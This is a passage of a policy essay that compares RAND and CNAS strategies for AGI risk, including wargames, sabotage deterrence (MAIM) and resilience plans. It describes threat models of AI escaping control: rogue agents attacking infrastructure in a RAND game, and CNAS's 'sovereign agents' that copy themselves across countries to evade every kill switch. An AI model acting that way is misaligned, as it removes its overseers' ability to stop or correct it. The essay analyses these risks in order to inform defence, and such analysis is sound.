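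Brundage blames speed, noting that AI companies used to hold some finished models back for many months but by 2025 typically gave outside testers only days or weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind said in their safety policies that they might relax safeguards if competitors did. Brundage expects governments to face the same temptation and, like Scharre, worries about a "flash war" between automated systems.

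Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks slow, opaque progress toward AGI is more dangerous than fast progress, because leaders who cannot see how close a rival is will assume the worst. She wants development to move quickly but openly enough for governments to follow one another's progress, for example through published test results and tracking of compute. She also hopes AGI will help leaders foresee how a crisis could escalate.

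Kreps assumes much of the openness her argument needs. A race gives each side a reason to hide what it has, and she concedes that a country that opens up alone may lose by doing so. Leaders would also struggle to know whether to trust AGI's predictions about a war. As Fearon notes, there is no real test data for such events, so a misleading forecast could look as good as an accurate one. Kreps and Brundage both want more transparency but disagree about whether it can survive a race, and the companies' behavior so far supports Brundage's view.

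Karl Mueller of RAND is less worried than either of them. He thinks war would most likely start with a preventive attack to stop a rival's AI program before it succeeds. But leaders usually avoid wars in which they expect heavy losses, and China may prefer to let American labs do the expensive work and then copy them. Mueller groups ways to discourage an attack under three aims: making it likely to fail, threatening retaliation, and making peace more attractive. Covert sabotage is harder to deter because a government cannot credibly threaten an attacker who expects to stay hidden.

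Mueller also advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential. This advice is slightly awkward for RAND, because Chinese officials can read Mitre's Senate testimony about decisive wonder weapons. Mitre said only that AGI *might* produce them, but an anxious reader may discount that qualifier.

The remaining two contributors, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, think conventional arms control will fail because civilian and military AI are so alike that inspectors would have to look closely enough to expose commercial and military secrets. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognizable, for instance through distinct hardware or watermarks. Brundage is more hopeful about verification because governments can track advanced chips and large data centers, but he concedes that outside observers probably cannot tell what the chips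 are doing. The cartel would help only if its members marked their military systems honestly, and they would have the strongest reason to cheat on the most important ones.

### Why solving one problem can worsen another

Mitre stresses that progress on one problem can undermine progress on another, as his example of the million programmers shows. If the US government classifies the model and restricts access to it, criminals will find it harder to get, but American companies and most of the military will not learn to use it, and Beijing may conclude that Washington is preparing a secret cyber weapon. If the company releases the model freely, adoption will speed up and China will have less to guess about, but a criminal can then remove the safeguards and run as many programmers as his computers can handle.

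Slowing down to test the model reduces the risk of losing control of it but adds to the fear of falling behind that drives Scharre's security dilemma.

Kreps's proposal has the same conflict. She welcomes the Trump administration's support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because outsiders can inspect them. Open weights may reassure a rival government, but they are a poor way to keep nonexperts from getting dangerous help.

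Some measures avoid such a trade-off. Mueller recommends better ways to trace covert attacks, and backup systems that let a country recover from them. Neither threatens a rival much, so a government unsure which of the five problems is most serious could sensibly start with these.

### What happens when officials play it out

RAND also explores these conflicts through policy games called the Day After AGI exercises, which Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. Ten to 16 people play the president's top national security officials for two hours, without preparation. A facilitator, acting as national security advisor, asks them what to recommend. In the second turn the crisis develops, usually for the worse, and they must reconsider their recommendations. Note-takers record what the players wanted to know, which tools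 they lacked and which plans they wished already existed.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six games about a race with China. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a program to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks for government support.

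Players struggled to judge whether either claim was true, and they disagreed about what to do. Some worried most about falling behind and wanted to hold back China's program or speed up America's with money, looser energy rules or access to government data. Those most worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. The longer players expected the first-mover advantage to last, the more seriously they considered options that could destabilize relations with China.

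The Robot Insurgency scenario begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems that kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading through the world's computers and taking over factories. Smith and colleagues ran this game four times, starting in spring 2025.

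The players could not choose a response without knowing who the attacker was. If it was China, they wanted to prepare for a fight over Taiwan, but if it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. Doing both would be very hard, so a wrong guess in the first week could ruin the response in the second. Players in every game wanted a back channel to Beijing set up before any such crisis. This is probably the most useful result of the series, because it identifies a small step that officials could take now.

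The games support only limited conclusions, however. Current or former government officials filled only 17 of the 50 places in the Robot Insurgency runs. Analysts from RAND and other organizations took the rest, and in one game nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. Everyone played an American, so we can't learn from the games how Chinese leaders would react. The games also aren't evidence that a rogue AI is likely, since RAND wrote one into the script. Players' calls for a plan are weak evidence too, because people who face an invented emergency without a plan will nearly always say they need one.

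The games can show where officials' choices depend on facts they do not have, and which of their preferred responses conflict. Rich Girven of RAND describes the reports as evidence of "how human reasoning operates under extreme technological uncertainty", which is about right. Smith and colleagues suggest that future players could have some of the tools that earlier ones asked for, such as quick attribution, which would better test whether the tools help.

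The five problems barely mention economic and social disruption, the subject of the largest set of games. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma et al., November 2026) covers 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026 by people from government, business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers faster than existing safety nets could cope. The report's main conclusion is that economic and social disruption could outpace all of the government's current tools.

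The players' warnings expose a gap in Mitre's list, though they are not a labor market forecast. The list is mostly about threats from rivals, criminals and machines. A country could avoid all of those and still be in serious trouble if millions of people lost their jobs, or if a few people who controlled AGI no longer needed anyone else's cooperation to govern.

### Should governments plan for AGI at all?

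Some analysts think the idea of AGI misdirects policy. *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), a Center Square commentary also on CNAS's website, argues that the term is arbitrary and has no clear definition. It says the White House was right to leave the term out of its 2025 AI Action Plan, and that officials should focus on deploying AI carefully, guided by evidence. It adds that alarming predictions bring AI companies more users, data and revenue.

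Later in 2025, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn made the related argument in Foreign Affairs that the pursuit of AGI distracts Washington from adopting the AI it already has. Horowitz co-edited the volume with RAND, so he is not against studying AGI, but he objects to what governments neglect while they wait for it.

RAND's answer is that uncertainty is a reason to prepare, which is also the reason Mitre and Predd give for studying AGI in the first place. In RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025), which also appeared in Foreign Affairs, Matan Chorev and Predd argue that leaders must be ready to adapt their plans whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about AI's prospects. Contingency plans cost little compared with data centers or a war. Mitre also wants the military to experiment with current AI and give it to operators, which is close to what Horowitz and Kahn want.

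So the objection is weak against contingency planning but much stronger against policies that stake a great deal on AGI arriving soon and giving the winner a lasting advantage. The Two Moonshots games show how easily contingency planning can lead to such policies. According to Predd and colleagues, players who believed in a first-mover advantage favored aggressive action that would require the government to bypass its usual procedures. They were responding to a company's claim about a threshold that nobody could define.

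Progress in 2026 has made it much harder to dismiss warnings about AGI as marketing. By late in the year, AI had solved famous open problems in mathematics and was writing most of the code at the leading labs, so a million expert programmers no longer sounds far-fetched. In RAND's volume, Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which now looks too slow. Brundage predicted that AI would surpass people in almost all of coding and math by the end of 2025, which was too early but much closer.

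The complaint about definitions has held up better. AI now does things that many people once expected only from AGI, but they still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2026), participants in a January 2026 workshop wanted to judge strategic risk by what systems can do, such as automating research or working alone for long periods. That would serve officials better than waiting for a company to announce AGI. RAND could adopt this approach without changing much else, since Mitre's best example is about programming.

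The same progress makes it harder for RAND to justify listing five problems and keeping an open mind about all of them, which was reasonable when AGI seemed remote. There is now better evidence for AI giving nonexperts dangerous help and for AI systems escaping control than for a decisive wonder weapon. An official with a limited budget needs to know which problem to deal with first, and Mitre did not rank them in his testimony.

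## How would each institution handle the approach of AGI?

Since Mitre presented his five problems, authors at both institutions have turned to strategy. Most of them want the United States to stay at or near the front in AI and to keep talking to China. They differ most over what Washington should do if China seems about to build AGI first. Jacob Stokes of CNAS wants the government to work out in advance when it might intervene to stop China, and to prepare to steal the technology if China succeeds. Several RAND authors would rather make the United States harder to hurt, because they think threats against a rival's AI program could start a war.

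### How much is a lead worth?

In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Stokes assumes that AGI exists or soon will, rather than trying to forecast it, and asks how it would change the balance of power. He argues that AGI would not make a country dominant by itself. The country would have to use it for valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and might sometimes fail. For example, if an AGI designed an excellent missile, the country would still need a factory to build it.

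Stokes describes five ways AGI could shift power between the two countries: economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, large-scale misalignment or loss of control, and the political effects that follow. Mitre's list mostly leaves out growth and politics. Stokes also treats loss of control as a way for a country to lose power, so the winner of a race to AGI could be the first to suffer from it.

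RAND's Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the race has a finish line. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or far exceeds people at thousands of tasks, to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields. Scientists would still have to validate discoveries, and companies would still have to manufacture new products. He thinks some fields, such as biology and strategic decision-making, are so complicated that even an enormous increase in intelligence would not bring proportionate gains. If he is right, no country will suddenly gain overwhelming power over another.

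Events in 2026 support only part of this. AI advanced much further in mathematics and programming than in most other work, which fits Mazarr's prediction of uneven progress. But it advanced very quickly in those two fields, and programming is the skill that matters most for Mitre's "splendid first cyber strike", so the unevenness is not reassuring in this case.

Both men also doubt that China is racing toward AGI. Stokes considers four interpretations of Beijing's behavior and concludes that the truth is a messy mix. AGI is becoming a higher priority for the Chinese government, but it does not guide Chinese AI researchers as it does Silicon Valley, and may never. Mazarr cites reports that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. He warns that this could change if one side came to expect a strategic defeat.

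Stokes and Mazarr nevertheless differ on American technology policy. Stokes wants to keep American resources and technology from aiding China's AI development. Mazarr wants enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, an aim he describes as "staying even". Two countries can stay even at once, so a rival can accept that goal more easily than an American drive for dominance. But it is hard to aim for, because neither government can measure the other's progress well and each will want some margin for error.

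In another RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Brian Jackson (2026) treats resilience and risk management as core parts of a competitive strategy. This is sensible, because a country whose AI systems cause a disaster may have to switch many of them off and would then lose ground to a more careful rival.

### The proposal to deter AGI with sabotage

The best-known plan for stopping a rival comes from outside both institutions. In their 2025 report *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack the other without suffering ruinous retaliation.

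Under MAIM, a state that tries to get sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might secretly degrade a training run or, at the extreme, physically destroy data centers. This prospect is meant to deter governments from trying. Hendrycks and his co-authors combine deterrence with limits on the spread of advanced chips and efforts to remain competitive.

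Mazarr and two RAND colleagues objected that the threat was not credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. They also saw no obvious threshold at which a government should attack, and doubted that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify a war. A country that fears sabotage might also speed up its own AI development, they argued, because superintelligence might let it block the attack.

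A hypothetical example shows how serious the intelligence problem is. Suppose China has a 5 percent chance of being close to a decisive breakthrough in any given year. American intelligence would detect a real one 90 percent of the time, but would raise a false alarm in 20 percent of the years without one. Over 1,000 such years, there would be 45 true alarms and 190 false ones, so a government that attacked at every alarm would be wrong about four times in five. Even if analysts cut the false alarm rate to 2 percent, nearly a third of the alarms would still be false.

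Mazarr also argues that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War, because nuclear deterrence rested on each side's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, whereas MAIM would make striking first a standing policy. He and his colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would watch the other with near paranoia.

AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies to a different complaint from RAND's Iskander Rehman and colleagues, who had called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". It argues that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act, and that threatening to sabotage it is self-defense. This is a fair answer about who would be to blame, but the threat could start a war even if it is justified.

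MAIM has a better defense against the charge that it isn't credible, because a saboteur could spoil one important training run without destroying hundreds of targets, and possibly without using any missiles. Mazarr's objection is therefore much stronger against air strikes than against hacking. But spoiling one run would probably only delay a determined government, and would give it a reason to retaliate and to hide its next attempt.

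### RAND's alternative: ride it out

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue instead that states race because they expect an overwhelming first-mover advantage, and that an all-out race is itself a serious danger to the United States. Their strategy, AGI Rideout, aims to help the country avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

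This involves making the American AI ecosystem more resilient, so that an attack would not cripple it, and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled military capabilities, which may change quickly. If both efforts succeed, an adversary has less to gain from aggression, American developers can continue working, and American leaders keep more options.

David Frelinger and Karl Mueller drew on the developments that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Missile submarines, probably the most familiar of these, were likely to survive a surprise attack, so leaders did not have to launch everything at the first warning. An AI company that kept protected copies of its models and spare computing power in several places would similarly let a president wait before responding.

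Mazarr's own plan, Resilient Equilibrium, also centers on resilience. He suggests dispersing and concealing AI infrastructure, protecting it against physical and digital attack, and preparing society to operate when important systems fail. The plan also includes much better intelligence on AI programs, continued investment, and formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI progress.

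These plans are hard to combine with MAIM, which works only while AI projects stay vulnerable to sabotage. If China cannot sabotage American data centers, it cannot use that threat to restrain whoever runs them, so each improvement in American resilience weakens MAIM. A Chinese official who believed in MAIM might also see the new defenses as preparation for a bid for dominance.

Rideout's weakness is that it depends on defenders keeping up with attackers. Spare data centers are useful against missiles but much less so against an AI that finds flaws in every network faster than people can repair them. Some capabilities for countering Chinese weapons could also help the United States attack, which would bring back the security dilemma. Still, Rideout looks like a better choice than MAIM. Much of the work would be useful even if AGI never arrived, because ordinary hackers and power failures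 also damage data centers.

### CNAS's harder options

Stokes divides the approach of AGI into four phases: both countries are pursuing it, one is about to reach it, only one has it, and both have it. The second phase is probably the most dangerous, because the country that is behind may think it is running out of time to act.

Stokes wants officials to run an exercise on whether and how Washington should try to block a Chinese AGI. He has said the options to examine range from diplomacy and espionage to cyberattacks and military strikes on data centers, including strikes before China has AGI. He wants agencies to work out what intelligence they would need and which facilities they would attack, and to consider the risk of a general war. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, thinks bombing data centers over what they might do in the future would be extremely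 reckless.

Running the exercise is reasonable, and it might well persuade officials that strikes would fail. But Stokes's own analysis gives them little reason to go beyond the exercise. If AGI does not automatically bring dominance, it is hard to justify risking a nuclear war to keep China from getting it. He also warns that the four phases may blur together if AGI is not a single event and outsiders cannot observe it. Nobody would then know when to intervene, which was Mazarr's objection to MAIM.

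Stealing AGI fits Stokes's argument better than a strike does. The United States can wait until China has something worth stealing, so a false alarm would do much less harm. Theft also leaves the Chinese system intact, and the United States has plenty of chips to run a stolen model. Stokes thinks China's alleged record of stealing American technology would justify the theft. He acknowledges that American intelligence agencies have not been organized to gather technological secrets for decades.

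Other writing on CNAS's website is more cautious. A commentary in The Dispatch (2025), which CNAS also posted, called for humility in a debate whose proposals ranged from an AGI "Manhattan Project" to military preemption. It said nobody knew whether AGI was possible or what it would do.

Beba Cibralic's RAND paper *The Strategist's Dilemma* (2026) offers a moral test for all these plans. In her view, leaders have special duties to their own citizens, but also a duty to prevent grave harm to people of any nationality. They should first rule out some strategies because of the risk of an irreversible catastrophe, and may then favor their own citizens when choosing among the rest. She argues against simply weighing one duty against the other.

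Cibralic's test seems to rule out a strike that carries a real risk of nuclear war. But a supporter of the strike could reply that an unsafe Chinese AGI might also be catastrophic, so doing nothing fails the test too. The test is most useful when only one choice could end in catastrophe, because otherwise officials still have to compare probabilities that nobody knows.

### Talking to China, and checking what it does

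Both institutions want talks. Michael Chase and William Marcellino of RAND argued in August 2025 that AGI could make conflict more likely but could also give both countries reasons to reduce risks together. They thought some cooperation would probably leave both better off but would take deliberate diplomacy. Among Mitre's five problems, the best candidates for cooperation are those in which the threat comes from neither government. Neither wants a terrorist to build a pathogen or an AI system to escape control, but each would like a wonder weapon of its own.

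In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) name two prerequisites for benefiting from AI: stability between states, and an environment in which people live alongside AI and keep "meaningful agency", or real control over their lives. Each depends on the other, because governments that expect a war will not take the time to build safe institutions for AI, and a government that loses control of its AI can't make reliable promises to a rival. This framing can help hawks and safety advocates see that they need each other, but it does not tell an official which prerequisite to put first when money or time runs short.

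Diplomacy has advanced a little. President Trump and President Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. In August, Stokes wrote that the prospects for AI diplomacy had improved and recommended raising AGI with both China and American allies. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), a collection of expert commentary dated September 2, previewed a visit by Xi to Washington, with decisions on chip restrictions and Chinese open-source models still to come. Stokes said the best result to hope for was that both sides would find the talks constructive.

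American pressure continued. Six days after that collection appeared, US agencies accused Chinese companies of distillation, and the licensing rule for overseas data centers took effect in November.

Both institutions' strategies are less developed on verification. Stokes wants a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems. Mazarr expects intelligence on AI to become more important than intelligence on foreign militaries. Both describe what a government can learn about its rival without permission. That helps with verification, but an agreement also needs promises that can be checked. Satellites can count large data centers and estimate how much power they use, so a limit on their size might work. The promise Mazarr proposes, not to attack AI programs, is much harder to check, because no inspector could prove that a government has no plans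 for sabotage. He concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough, and treats them as a base for further measures.

### Guarding against loss of control

Mazarr expected a long series of separate AI emergencies, some caused by criminals and others by systems acting on their own, and thought the first might come within months. Containment failures in summer 2026 prompted many warnings about rogue AI, although Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026), in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, called claims of an imminent AGI apocalypse spurious.

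CNAS has since published a report on the subject, *Sovereign Agents: The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control*. Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) summarizes the report's concern as agents that never stop, in contrast to agents that go rogue during a task. An agent that breaks rules to finish a job may stop when the job is done, and its owner can usually turn off the computer it runs on. But if an agent keeps itself running indefinitely and has copies on machines in many countries, no single owner or government can turn them all off.

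Resilience has an advantage over sabotage and espionage because officials can build it before they know who the attacker is. The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency games struggled because they could not tell whether China or a rogue AI had attacked them. Secure networks and backup power systems help in both cases. But resilience only limits the damage and does not make AI systems more likely to do what people want. Mazarr mentions alignment and control only as the last item in a long list of measures.

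### Can Washington threaten Beijing and still bargain with it?

Stokes recommends withholding technology from China, preparing to steal from it and studying how to stop its AI program, but also talking to it. He thinks rivalry and the need to coordinate will always conflict, and that officials should manage this tension rather than choose unmanaged competition or unrealistic cooperation.

History gives him some support. In May 1972 President Nixon mined the harbors of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. Less than three weeks later, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement and their first agreements to limit nuclear arms. American restrictions on selling technology to the Soviets stayed in place throughout. Soviet leaders could sign without believing that the United States was friendly, as long as they believed that the agreements served both countries and that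 they could tell if the Americans cheated.

Mazarr makes a strong argument that threats to attack AI programs encourage secrecy and make any crisis less stable. Verification makes this worse, because if Beijing lets inspectors learn which data center is training its best model, it also shows the Pentagon which one to bomb. The more seriously China takes the threat of a strike, the less it can safely reveal, and American analysts will then raise more false alarms. The nuclear agreements of 1972 avoided this problem because the United States and the Soviet Union both had submarines that could survive an attack, so neither gave up its deterrent by letting the other count its missiles.

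Whether a threat is compatible with talks depends on the threat. Withholding chips is compatible, since Beijing can see the policy and knows roughly how much it loses as a result. It would help negotiations more if Washington said what China could do to have the limits relaxed, but Stokes's recommendation to keep American technology from aiding China leaves little room for that. Spying is also compatible, because each government already assumes the other does it.

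Preparing to strike is the hardest step to reconcile with an offer of cooperation. This is less of a problem for Stokes than for supporters of MAIM, because officials can run his exercise in secret and never act on it, whereas MAIM can deter Beijing only if Beijing knows about the threat and believes it. If Washington keeps a plan for strikes, it should probably begin with agreements that do not require China to expose its AI program, such as a crisis hotline or a shared procedure for reporting AI systems that have escaped control.
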